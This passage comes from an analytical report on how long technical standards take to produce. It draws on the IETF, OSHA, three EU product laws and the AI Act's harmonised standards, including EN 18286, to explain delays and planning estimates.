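T is the number of days to consensus, S is 1 for a standard and 0 for an unendorsed document, and D is the commercial share in percentage points. The term β measures delays that affect everything a commercial group writes, and τ measures the extra delay that affects only standards, which Simcoe attributes to conflict over the outcome.

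His main estimate of τ was 7.8 days per percentage point. The commercial share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, so commercialisation added about 234 days (7.8 × 30), or nearly eight months, to a typical standard. The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when he compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors had moved controversial proposals off the standards track.

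The delay was greatest in areas such as applications, where firms were launching new products, and close to zero in the established rules for routing data. Proposals by academic and non-profit authors were also delayed by about five more months in the main analysis. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to offer opponents in a compromise because they cannot trade patent licences or support on other standards.

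Some delay is useful because a committee that waits may find a better technical solution, so a deadline that forces an early agreement could produce a worse standard. In Simcoe's theoretical model, bargaining lasts too long only if members stand to gain from different outcomes and also find it costly to compensate one another.

Similar conflicts could arise over AI safety standards. If a committee must choose between two tests for bias and a firm's product passes only one, the firm has a reason to hold out for that test. But the conflict may be milder than at the IETF, where everyone must use the same solution for their computers to communicate. A safety standard can allow several methods, although each added method makes it harder to write clauses precise enough for the Commission to cite. Simcoe's figure of eight months is therefore evidence that commercial conflict matters, but planners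 can't simply add it to a European schedule.

### When a government agency writes the rules

A government agency can take years to write a standard, even though it doesn't need consensus among firms. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined the 58 significant rules that the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, completed between 1981 and 2010. The rules took an average of 7 years and 9 months, ranging from 15 months to about 19 years.

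GAO measured from OSHA's public announcement of the work or, failing that, the subject's first appearance on its published agenda, to the final rule. On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal, so most of the time came before the formal debate on a text. Of the 58 rules GAO listed, 16 took ten years or more. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a GAO director told a congressional hearing that "in some cases" the auditors could not tell why OSHA took so long.

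The causes of delay that GAO could identify had more to do with law and politics than with technical disagreement. OSHA must show that a rule is technically and economically feasible in every affected industry, which requires visiting workplaces that may refuse entry. A survey of employers takes at least a year to develop and get approved. Courts examine the evidence for OSHA's rules more strictly than the evidence for most other agencies' rules. Changes in political priorities also took staff away from projects under way.

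The quickest of the 58 rules updated OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals. It took 15 months, from October 1987 to January 1989, but a court later struck down the whole rule, so speed alone is a poor measure of a process. The slowest rule, on scaffolds in construction, took 19.1 years.

Deadlines may have shortened the process. The nine rules for which Congress or the courts had set time frames took 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100 months, calculated from GAO's figures as (58 × 93 − 9 × 55) ÷ 49. The comparison does not prove that a deadline alone would halve the time, because at least three of the nine were also exempt from some procedural steps, and Congress may have chosen subjects on which action was already likely.

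OSHA's average is a poor basis for predicting how long an AI standard will take. An OSHA rule creates a new legal duty, and the agency must justify the rule's costs, while a harmonised standard provides a way to meet a duty the legislature has already created. The study is more useful to a lawmaker considering whether a public authority, rather than a standards body, should write technical rules.

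### Choosing a comparison group

A planner can estimate how long a new AI Act standard will take from similar past projects. The closest group with a published average is harmonised standards, because they go through the same votes, legal assessments and citation process. The 3.1-year average applies if the work begins in Europe, and the 4.4-year average if the committee builds on an ISO or IEC text. Using the 0.7 years reported for citation in 2026, the total time from adoption of the request to citation is 3.9 years (0.1 + 3.1 + 0.7) or 5.2 years (0.1 + 4.4 + 0.7), respectively.

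These averages still need correcting, above all because an average for published standards leaves out projects that are still running, and slow projects are the most likely to be missing. Suppose ten committees start work at the same time. Six finish after 24, 26, 28, 30, 34 and 38 months, an average of 30 months, and the other four are still working after 48 months. The average for all ten is at least 37.2 months ((180 + 4 × 48) ÷ 10), and the median is 36 months. A planner can avoid this error by selecting projects by start date and keeping the unfinished ones in the group.

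An average of finished standards leaves out slower projects still under way, which matters especially in a young field. When SC 42 wrote its 2020 plan, it had added 11 of its 21 active projects within the previous year, so only the fastest could have finished soon afterwards. In October 2026, the only finished standard for the AI Act was EN 18286 on quality management, which was also the quickest project. About 40% of the drafts in Simcoe's full sample never led to a publication or were still unfinished. When he included them in a separate analysis, the effect of commercial conflict remained.

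Projects also look shorter when they are timed from a later starting point. ISO and IEC opened the ballot on ISO/IEC 42007, a proposed standard for assessing AI systems, on 2 July 2024 and, according to ISO/IEC (2024), registered it as a project on 14 November 2024. Counting from registration leaves out those 135 days and any work on the proposal before the ballot. In Europe, counting from the start of drafting leaves out an average of 1.8 years for preparing and accepting the Commission's request. That time is relevant to a lawmaker if the Commission has not yet made a request, but a firm following an existing draft can leave it out.

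General averages also combine easy standards with hard ones. The new projects ISO (2026) listed in July 2026 include a method for measuring gold in jewellery, a system for writing traditional Mongolian in Latin letters and a cybersecurity framework for smart cities. All three have a 36-month target, though they are unlikely to be equally hard to agree on. The European averages also cover many products with established test methods. An AI safety standard that must define a new test and choose a threshold would probably take longer than most standards in these averages.

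These corrections all lengthen the estimate, but an AI standard can also move faster than similar projects if its committee starts with a mature draft, or if political pressure brings more experts or permission to skip steps. Planners should shorten the estimate only for advantages the project already has, such as a complete draft or a shortcut that the standards bodies have formally adopted.

Finished international AI standards are the comparison group closest in subject to the new project, but there are too few of them to show how often a project takes five years instead of three. The European group is larger but less similar, so a planner can take the central estimate from its average and check it against the AI records. To estimate the longest plausible delay, the planner needs the individual records of slow and cancelled projects, because an average does not show them.

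## Earlier EU laws whose deadlines came before their standards

Between 2017 and 2024, the EU adopted at least three product laws with fixed compliance dates before the Commission had cited any standard to support them: the Medical Device Regulation, the cybersecurity rules for connected radio equipment and the Cyber Resilience Act. Unlike averages, the record of each law shows where the time went.

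| | Radio equipment cybersecurity | Medical Device Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | 29 October 2021 | 5 April 2017 | 23 October 2024 |
| Standards requested | 5 August 2022 | 14 April 2021, after a first request failed in June 2020 | 3 February 2025 |
| Deadline for the standards | 30 September 2023, later 30 June 2024 | About three years from the request, later extended | 30 August 2026 to 30 October 2027 |
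| First standard published | 14 August 2024 | 2019 (update of an older standard) | 18 November 2026 |
| First citation | 30 January 2025 | 19 July 2021 | None announced by 19 November 2026 |
| Original date of application | 1 August 2024 | 26 May 2020 | 11 December 2027 |
| Final date of application | 1 August 2025 | 26 May 2021 for new devices, end of 2027 or 2028 for many existing ones | 11 December 2027 |
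| From first citation to original date | −182 days | −419 days | Not yet known |
| From first citation to final date | +183 days | −54 days for new devices | At most +388 days |

Subtracting firms' implementation time from the figures in the last two rows gives the margin. For example, a radio manufacturer that needed eight months after citation to implement the standard had a margin of about −2 months.

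### Connected radio equipment

The Radio Equipment Directive covers products that communicate by radio, such as phones, routers and wireless baby monitors. Some of its requirements have no effect until the Commission decides which products they cover. In October 2021 the Commission activated three of these, on harm to networks, the protection of personal data and privacy, and fraud. They were to apply from 1 August 2024 under Delegated Regulation 2022/30.

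The Commission did not request the standards until nine months later, and it set a deadline of 30 September 2023, which left just under 14 months to produce the first harmonised standards on the subject. Even under the shorter periods due in 2027, the fixed stages of the procedure take 17.3 months with a formal vote, excluding the time needed to write the standards. CEN and CENELEC could have met the deadline only if they had started with a nearly complete draft and made no technical changes after the public enquiry.

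They asked for at least nine more months. On 20 July 2023 the Commission postponed the date of application by a year in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023), explaining that the lack of harmonised standards made compliance "very cumbersome".

The Commission received 45 responses to its consultation on the delay, 36 of them from industry. Some respondents wanted the duties to start urgently because they worried about insecure devices already on sale, while others asked for a longer postponement. Some laboratories considered themselves ready. The Commission replied that manufacturers could comply early if they wished, and that nothing justified a longer delay than CEN and CENELEC had requested, according to the memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2023).

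*CE marking cybersecurity*, which Hørthe (2024) wrote for the test laboratory Nemko, gives 30 June 2024 as the new target for the standards. Meeting it would have left 397 days for citation and implementation. CEN and CENELEC made the first part, EN 18031-1, available 45 days late, on 14 August 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18031-1:2024* (2024). The Commission took another 169 days to cite the three-part series. Firms therefore had 183 days (397 − 45 − 169), or six months, between citation and the new date. Without the postponement, the rules would have applied to them six months before the citation.

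The Commission cited EN 18031 faster than it usually cites radio equipment standards. ETSI reported in 2023 that the 15 radio standards in the most recent batch had been cited an average of 352 days after publication. At that pace, the Commission would have cited EN 18031 on 1 August 2025, the day the duties began, and the extra year would have given firms no time with a cited standard before they had to comply.

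### How the restrictions affected self-assessment

Firms could start work from the published text of EN 18031 in August 2024, almost a year before the radio rules applied. But under those rules a manufacturer may assess its own product only if it applies the relevant parts of the standard and the European Commission's restrictions do not affect the product. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. Firms that had planned to assess their own products learned the final restrictions only on 30 January 2025, from the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025).

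One restriction excluded the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" from the presumption of conformity. This made little practical difference because those sections contain explanations and examples, not requirements.

Two others concerned choices that the standard left to manufacturers. All three parts let a manufacturer sell a device whose user never has to set a password. The Commission considered this unsafe, so the maker of a wireless speaker that allows this loses the presumption of conformity unless it removes the option. The second part also offers several kinds of access control for toys and childcare products, but some of these controls may not work with parental control. A baby monitor's maker has to choose one that does. These firms might need to redesign a product late, but they could still assess it themselves.

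Manufacturers of some devices that handle money had no such remedy. The third part of the standard lists four ways to secure software updates. The Commission judged that none of them was sufficient alone to protect financial assets, so it withdrew the presumption of conformity from the assessment criteria in the clause on updates. Wherever that clause applies, an outside assessment is mandatory "regardless of the design of the product", according to the Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*.

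Suppose a firm had designed a payment terminal to the published standard and planned to assess it in-house. It now had six months to find a notified body, submit its documents and obtain a certificate. When the Commission issued the guidance, it counted 24 notified bodies competent for this work. Although EN 18031-3 was cited in the Official Journal, the citation did not give this firm a usable standard on fraud. A planner who records only the citation date would overestimate how much time such a firm had to spare.

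### Medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation replaced directives from the 1990s after several safety scandals, including one over breast implants that a manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone. It requires stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies, which must assess all medium- and high-risk devices before sale. The EU adopted it on 5 April 2017 and set it to apply from 26 May 2020.

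*EC Seeks Feedback on New and Revised MDR/IVDR Standards* (Mulero, 2019) reported that the Commission was still seeking comments on a draft request for the standards more than two years after the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) was adopted. CEN and CENELEC rejected the request on 16 June 2020, according to Medtech Insight's *What Next For Standards As CEN/CENELEC Reject MDR/IVDR Commission Request?*. The MDR would have started to apply three weeks earlier if the pandemic had not led to its postponement.

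The dispute was about how European standards relate to international ones. The Commission wanted the standards to cover only the EU's legal requirements and to contain no definitions that differed from those in EU law, according to *Developments in the standardization request for harmonized standards* by BSI, the British standards body. Most European standards for medical devices are adopted international standards, so CEN and CENELEC could not simply rewrite their scope and definitions to suit EU law.

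The Commission adopted a second request on 14 April 2021. It asked for revisions of about 201 existing standards and for 27 new ones over three years, according to Mezher (2021), in *MDR/IVDR*. These figures also cover a related regulation on diagnostic tests. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request on 12 May, two weeks before the Medical Device Regulation began to apply, according to BSI's *Standardization request approved for standards to support regulations for medical devices*.

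No standard carried a presumption of conformity with the regulation on its first day. Fifty-four days later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) cited the first five standards, four on sterilisation and one on tests for irritation. The committees had finished the sterilisation standards in 2019 and 2020, before the Commission issued its request. Firms could already read them, but the Commission could not cite any standards until CEN and CENELEC had accepted a request.

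By October 2024 the Commission had cited 26 standards for the regulation, 9% of the 277 it had requested, according to its *Standardisation state of play* (2024). The percentage was low partly because the list had grown. An amendment in May 2024 added standards and moved deadlines, according to AgencyIQ's *New MDR/IVDR standardization request adds standards, moves deadlines*.

EN 60601-1, the basic safety standard for medical electrical equipment, dates from 2006. The European Commission did not cite it under the new regulation until June 2026, five years after the duties began, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026). The same decision replaced a standard on labelling symbols, but lets manufacturers rely on the old version until 15 June 2031 because changing labels across production and distribution takes so long.

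The European Commission attributed the shortage to its own citation procedures, difficulties with the consultants who assess drafts, the standards bodies' long drafting procedures and lack of experts, the dependence on ISO and IEC, and rulings by the Court of Justice.

### Separating the causes of the medical device delays

The regulation's postponements were officially for reasons other than this shortage. The first postponement moved the date of application by a year, to 26 May 2021, so that authorities, hospitals and manufacturers could concentrate on the COVID-19 pandemic.

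The second, in March 2023, gave more time to devices with certificates under the old directives. Their manufacturers had until 26 May 2024 to obtain new certificates. The EU extended this deadline, under certain conditions, to 31 December 2027 for high-risk devices and 31 December 2028 for medium-risk ones, which added 43 and 55 months. The preamble, as EU Monitor reproduces it, cites insufficient capacity at notified bodies and a lack of preparation among manufacturers, especially smaller ones, as the reasons. In its 2025 proposal to revise the regulation, the European Commission gave the same two reasons and added a third, the regulation's much stricter requirements, but did not list missing standards.

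Notified bodies were in short supply, and each needed a new designation under the regulation. This took an average of 1,041 days, or 34 months, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the medical device rules. The two longest steps were checking how the body had corrected its shortcomings and the national authority's decision afterwards. A designated body usually takes another 13 to 24 months to issue a certificate covering both a product and its maker's quality system.

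If a body had applied when the regulation entered into force in May 2017 and taken the average time, it could have started work in March 2020. Its first certificates for new products would have arrived between April 2021 and March 2022, after the original deadline of May 2020. This calculation is approximate because some bodies were faster than average and the certification times come from more recent surveys. It still suggests that limited certification capacity would have delayed many new devices even if every standard had been ready.

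Manufacturers also contributed to slow certification. The European Commission found that they and the notified bodies accounted for about equal shares of the time. In its survey, 71.2% of notified bodies reported that more than half of the clinical and performance evaluations they received were incomplete or inaccurate.

Missing standards probably made certification harder. The Commission described the shortage as "one of the most significant problems" in implementing the regulation, particularly for manufacturers and notified bodies. It is hard to say how many months the shortage added, because the same firms were also collecting clinical evidence and waiting for assessors. Medium- and high-risk devices needed an outside assessment anyway, so a missing standard did not force them into one, as it could with radio equipment.

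The shortage of notified bodies also eased before the shortage of standards, so lawmakers cannot assume that fixing one will fix the other. By October 2025, there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices and firms no longer considered capacity a main problem, but the Commission had cited only 36 standards for the regulation.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU, including routers, operating systems, browsers and password managers. It overlaps substantially with the radio equipment rules, and Product Compliance Institute's *Cybersecurity* (2025) covers the repeal of those rules. Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

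The European Commission started earlier this time, drafting its request for standards while the law was still going through the legislature. It issued the request on 3 February 2025, 103 days after the law was adopted, compared with nine months for the radio rules and four years for medical devices.

The request covers general standards for all products and specific standards for particular ones, such as routers. The table compares the deadlines for these standards with their status when the Commission announced the first publication. The CRA Guide takes the deadlines from the Commission's published answers on the Act. The proposed new deadlines come from a draft amendment of July 2026. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) reported that the amendment would add two months to the deadlines falling in 2026.

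| Standards | Original deadline | Proposed deadline | Status on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for cyber resilience | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Published on 18 November |
| Handling of vulnerabilities | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Not published |
| Specific products (26 requested, in 31 documents) | 30 October 2026 | 30 December 2026 | Not published |
| Other general security requirements | 30 October 2027 | Unchanged | Not yet due |

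None of the standards originally due in 2026 was published by its original deadline. The standard on principles was published 80 days after its original deadline and 19 days after the proposed one, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The deadlines are for adoption, which comes before publication, so the real delay was somewhat shorter. The Commission attributed the need for more time to "procedural and technical complexities".

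The standards for specific products could still meet the proposed date. ETSI, which is drafting many of them, had 17 drafts in an approval procedure due to end between mid-September and mid-November 2026, according to ERP Today's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. These drafts matter most to makers of products the Act lists as important. For some of those products, as with radio equipment, manufacturers can assess their own compliance only if they apply a harmonised standard or an accepted alternative.

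The first standard came out 388 days before the main duties apply, but citation will use part of that time. If the Commission takes 169 days, as it did for EN 18031, it will cite the standard on 6 May 2027 and leave firms 219 days, or about seven months. At the average of 0.7 years that CEN-CENELEC reported for 2026, citation would come at the end of July and leave just over four months. At the same average, standards for specific products that arrive on 30 December 2026 would gain legal effect in mid-September 2027, three months before the duties start.

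The remaining general standards have a worse schedule, with a deadline only 42 days before the date of application. Even if the committees deliver on time and the Commission again needs only 169 days, citation will not come until 16 April 2028, four months after the duties begin. Manufacturers can read the texts earlier, and many products have a route to self-assessment that does not depend on harmonised standards. But no manufacturer can count on a presumption of conformity from these standards by December 2027, and the Commission could have foreseen this when it set the deadlines.

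### What the cases have in common

All three laws allowed less time than an average harmonised standard takes. The radio rules allowed 33 months from adoption to the original date of application, and the other two laws allowed 38 months each. According to averages reported by CEN-CENELEC and the Commission, a standard that begins in Europe takes about 47 months from adoption of the request to citation. The standards would therefore probably have been late even if the Commission had sent each request on the day the law was adopted.

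The committees for the two cybersecurity laws published their first standards faster than the average drafting time of 3.1 years, taking 24 months from the request for the radio law and 21.5 months for the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act figure covers only the first of more than 30 standards, and the slower ones will raise that law's average.

The causes of delay also differed. For medical devices, the largest delay was the four years before a valid request. For radio equipment, it came from an unrealistic drafting deadline, and citation then took nearly six months. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the request came promptly, but the timetable left almost no time to cite the last general standards. An early request therefore helps, but it does not make up for a schedule that leaves out the later stages.

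### How AI differs from these products

The committees in all three cases could build on established ways of testing products. EN 18031-1 includes tables that relate its requirements to older security standards for industrial systems and consumer devices. Most of the work on medical device standards was revising existing ones. The Cyber Resilience Act's committees could use EN 18031, which CEN-CENELEC's *New Cybersecurity Standards Support Compliance with RED Directive* calls a foundation for the new standards.

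Medical device manufacturers also have conventions for deciding how much testing is enough. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe one for checking whether an inspection method reliably finds defects:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Here n is the number of test items, C is the required confidence and R is the required reliability, and the method must catch every defect in the test. High-risk inspections typically use 95% confidence and 99% reliability. The formula gives 298.1 for these values, so the manufacturer needs 299 items. People can still disagree about whether 99% is high enough, but the manufacturer does not have to invent a method.

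AI committees often have to agree on the method as well as the threshold. For example, a formula for the sample size cannot determine which kind of unfairness to measure in software that ranks job applicants. Zanon Diaz and colleagues reviewed the AI Act standards and found that work on every area they listed was unfinished or had not begun. They also listed several published international AI standards that could help the committee.

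The AI Act also covers a wider range of harms than the radio rules, which set three security requirements for one family of products. The other two laws are closer to it in scope, since the medical device request lists 277 items and the Cyber Resilience Act covers most digital products. AI's lack of established tests is probably a more important difference than scope, and it makes the times in these cases more likely to underestimate than overestimate the time needed for AI.

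An AI standard that lets providers choose their own metrics or thresholds could draw the same objection as the password clauses in EN 18031. Providers that had relied on the published text would then learn of the problem only when the standard was cited in the Official Journal.

### How much three cases can prove

These cases include only laws whose deadlines came before their standards, so they cannot show how common the problem is. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every EU product law since the 2012 standardisation regulation that set a fixed date and needed new standards, then count how many had those standards in time.

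The three cases are also not fully independent. JTC 13, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote EN 18031 and was assigned to draft the principles for the Cyber Resilience Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN, CENELEC and ETSI Work Programme* (2025). A shortage of cybersecurity experts, for example, could slow both projects. The outcome of the Cyber Resilience Act is still open, since the Commission could cite the standards faster than before or the legislature could change the date.

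The cases are better evidence of how delays arise than of how often they occur. They come from different parts of the Commission and cover subjects as different as sterilisation and software updates, but in each one lawmakers set a date that left too little time for the whole process. Only the radio rules clearly support the stronger claim that late standards alone can cause the EU to postpone a law. The Commission gave the missing standards as its reason for that postponement, and no pandemic or general shortage of notified bodies explains it instead.

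## The AI Act standards from request to first citation, 2023 to 2026

The Commission adopted its request for AI Act standards on 22 May 2023, almost 14 months before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. For medical devices, radio equipment and digital products, it requested standards only after the EU had adopted the law. Even with this early start, the first AI Act standard took nearly 41 months from request to citation, and the rest were still in development in October 2026.

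### Two requests and two missed deadlines

JTC 21 had existed since June 2021 and had some warning of what the European Commission wanted. The Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022), dated 5 December, and its final request, *M/593* (2023), were both based on its proposal for the Act. CEN and CENELEC accepted M/593, which had a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament.

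That gave them about 23 months. A harmonised standard that begins in Europe takes an average of 38 months from request to publication (0.1 years for acceptance and 3.1 for drafting). The committee would have had to finish 15 months faster than average, on ten topics at once, while Parliament and the member states were still amending the law.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of "significant delays". The Commission had drafted a new request by 14 January 2025, the date on its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025). It adopted the request 160 days later, after the April deadline had passed.

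The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced M/593 with a new request, M/613. The new request kept the ten topics and aligned the detailed requirements with the final Act. It also required a progress report every three months and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025.

That deadline was 69 days away, and none of the requested drafts had gone to public enquiry. An enquiry vote lasts 84 days, so CEN and CENELEC would have missed the deadline even if every draft had been ready on the day the Commission adopted the request. Planners therefore could not use the deadline to predict when the standards would arrive.

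M/613 expires on 28 February 2027. Unless the Commission extends or replaces it, CEN and CENELEC cannot offer the Commission any AI Act standard they finish after that day.

### The stages of EN 18286

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, which is the set of procedures a provider uses to control design, testing, data, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The working group responsible for the standard agreed on a draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the November edition of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC takes part in JTC 21 and leads its inclusiveness group.

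| Event | Date | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts M/593 | 22 May 2023 | |
| Public enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 892 days (29.3 months) |
| Public enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 84 days (2.8 months) |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 140 days (4.6 months) |
| British edition published | 23 July 2026 | 42 days (1.4 months) |
| Commission cites the standard | 14 October 2026 | 83 days (2.7 months) |
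| **Total** | | **1,241 days (40.8 months)** |

The opening date of the enquiry comes from Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, but it is exactly 12 weeks before the closing date, and the vote normally lasts 12 weeks. The table takes the publication date from BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) because national bodies such as BSI sell the European text. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation, by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. The European Parliament's note gives October as the month of publication, which matches the citation rather than the release of the standard.

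About 72% of the time (892 of 1,241 days) passed before the enquiry opened. The work after that took less than a year.

The standard came out nearly 15 months after the first deadline, the end of April 2025, and almost 11 months after the second. Even so, it took 1,158 days (3.2 years) from request to publication, which is the European average for a harmonised standard. Citation took another 83 days, much less than the 2026 average of 0.7 years (about 256 days) or the 169 days for the radio standard EN 18031. The total was therefore about six months shorter than the 47 months implied by the averages, and nearly all of the difference came from the Commission's final review.

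This is a best case for the other AI Act standards. When the Commission cited EN 18286, those standards had already been under request for longer than an average standard takes to be published.

### Whether EN 18286 skipped the formal vote

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI Act standards could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry. EN 18286 was the first that could have used this shortcut, but it seems to have gone through a formal vote. The stage record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" as completed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also places the approval in June.

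Changes to the standard's scope also suggest that the committee revised the text and then put it to a vote. In the enquiry draft, the scope included the "improvement" of a quality management system and did not mention high-risk AI. The scope in the later record leaves out improvement and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations supplying high-risk systems. Under the shortcut, comments from the enquiry would have been left for the next version.

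The formal vote ended only 20 weeks after the enquiry closed. The ordinary procedure for a formal vote took 18 weeks at that time, which would have left the committee two weeks to deal with all the comments. CEN and CENELEC probably shortened some steps or ran them in parallel. The vote closed 174 days before the record's due date for this stage, 2 December 2026.

Skipping the vote would have saved at most those 20 weeks. If publication had still taken 42 days, EN 18286 could have come out on 5 March 2026 instead of 23 July, but without the corrections.

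### Why the EU could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, had already been published when the committee was drafting EN 18286. M/613 allows European standards to build on ISO and IEC texts, but only if they are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and in the overall aim of the management system.

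In ISO's management standards, risk means the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A firm whose software ranks job applicants would count a discrimination lawsuit as a risk in the ISO sense, and might accept that risk because few applicants sue. Under the Act, the firm has to start from the harm to applicants whom the software wrongly rejects, whether or not they complain. ISO/IEC 42001 does include an assessment of effects on individuals, but its purpose is to help an organisation reach its own goals.

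The enquiry draft of EN 18286, which CEN sent to its members, instead treats quality as meeting every duty that the Act places on providers. It has explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an annex on consulting the people a system may affect. Another annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which should help firms that already use the international standard to reuse their work.

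The mismatch may have caused a long delay. The ordinary European version of ISO/IEC 42001 took 5.5 months from enquiry to a national edition. If the text had suited the Act, and CEN and CENELEC had worked at that pace from the original's publication in December 2023, a European version could have been ready in mid-2024, two years before EN 18286. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the preparation before the enquiry, the legal annex and the Commission's checks. Even with another six months for those, the standard would have met the April 2025 deadline.

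### What delayed the drafts

The unrealistic deadline is enough to explain why EN 18286 was late, but not why the other standards were still unfinished after 41 months. The participants have offered several explanations, and there is some evidence to check them against.

Commission officials told JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a lack of technical expertise, according to the December edition of the ETUC newsletter. The committee had enough members, with around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for that meeting, but it seems to have lacked people to write particular texts. The same edition reported that the draft on datasets, for example, needed more contributions.

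The committee also worked on standards that nobody had requested for the Act. In September 2025 a draft on the competence of professional AI ethicists went to public enquiry, six weeks before EN 18286. The working group that drafted it was also responsible for two requested standards that had not yet reached public enquiry, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. On 30 September the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects outside the request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through enquiry and the working group has dealt with the comments. Part of the shortage therefore came from priorities that the boards could have changed earlier.

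In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in European standardisation has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and runs a website that tracks the standards, also reports heated disputes over working methods and the rules for taking part.

By December 2025 the working group was completing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on the draft risk management standard, which ask the group to look again at points in the text. At ten minutes each, 400 requests would take about 67 hours of meetings.

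But the same working group had agreed unanimously on EN 18286 two months earlier, so the size of the committee cannot explain the difference. The subject matter probably does. A standard on quality management can require a provider to have a procedure for, for example, approving changes to its system, and most firms already have one. A standard on risk management has to deal with how a provider judges whether a remaining risk to people's rights is acceptable, which the legislature left open.

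**No earlier standards on fundamental rights.** In a separate article on the delay, Smith points out that existing international standards don't cover parts of the Act, so the Commission was asking for standards where there was no established practice to write down. Two months before M/593, Galvagna (2023) had argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret what the Act requires for fundamental rights.

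The drafts give this explanation some support. When the Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements. A committee without agreed tests to draw on is likely to write vague requirements, though a large group can also do so because vague wording is easier to agree on. EN 18286 largely avoided the problem. Its enquiry draft refers readers to the EU's Charter and to an annex of the risk management standard, then a working draft, for more on the scope and strength of fundamental rights.

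**The drafts depend on one another.** That reference is also an example of how the standards overlap. A provider's accuracy tests feed into its risk assessment, and its logs are needed for human oversight. The Commission's review listed the "interplay" between the standards as another main problem. JTC 21 has a forum that looks for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms, and the cybersecurity group had to finish discussions with the other groups before submitting its draft.

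A committee can reduce this dependence by how it writes a standard. EN 18286 has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must apply to comply. It mentions the risk management draft only for information, so it could go ahead while that draft was unfinished. The overlap therefore created work but did not have to delay every standard. However, firms applying EN 18286 have less guidance on risk until the risk management standard is available.

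The committee worked from the Commission's proposal for the first 417 days after request M/593, because the final Act had not yet been published. Publication left 292 days until the deadline at the end of April 2025. The early work was not wasted, because the ten topics stayed the same, but some requirements changed, including Article 9's rule on residual risk.

If the original 709-day period had started when the Act's final text was published, it would have ended on 21 June 2026, and EN 18286 would have been about one month late instead of 15. The late text could explain most of the delay, but so could a deadline shorter than the average drafting time. One standard is not enough to separate the two explanations. The late text explains less and less of the delay to the other standards, which were still unfinished in October 2026, 27 months after the Act was published.

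**Drafts returned by the Commission.** The Commission has decided to have its own staff assess drafts of AI standards, instead of the outside consultants who usually do this. About a dozen officials carried out the February 2025 review, using the consultants' checklist. In the autumn, the cybersecurity group sent the Commission its draft before the enquiry, and the Commission identified several changes the text would need to give a presumption of conformity. The group then began what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting". It planned to finish a new version before Christmas and deal with comments until the end of January 2026, so the enquiry could not open before then.

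The Commission sees such checks as a way to avoid later delay, because a draft with the same faults might otherwise be refused after publication. EN 18286 was cited quickly, which fits this argument, but it is only one case and its subject was easier than most. In November 2025 the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before its enquiry. A long silence before an enquiry may therefore be followed by a shorter wait at the end.

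The lack of established methods seems the most convincing of these explanations for the unfinished standards. It accounts for the contrast between two drafts in the same working group. It would also make several of the other problems worse, because few people are expert in tests that don't exist yet, members have more to argue about, and the Commission is more likely to find a draft too vague. The evidence is not enough to work out how many months of the delay each cause added.

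### The acceleration measures of October 2025

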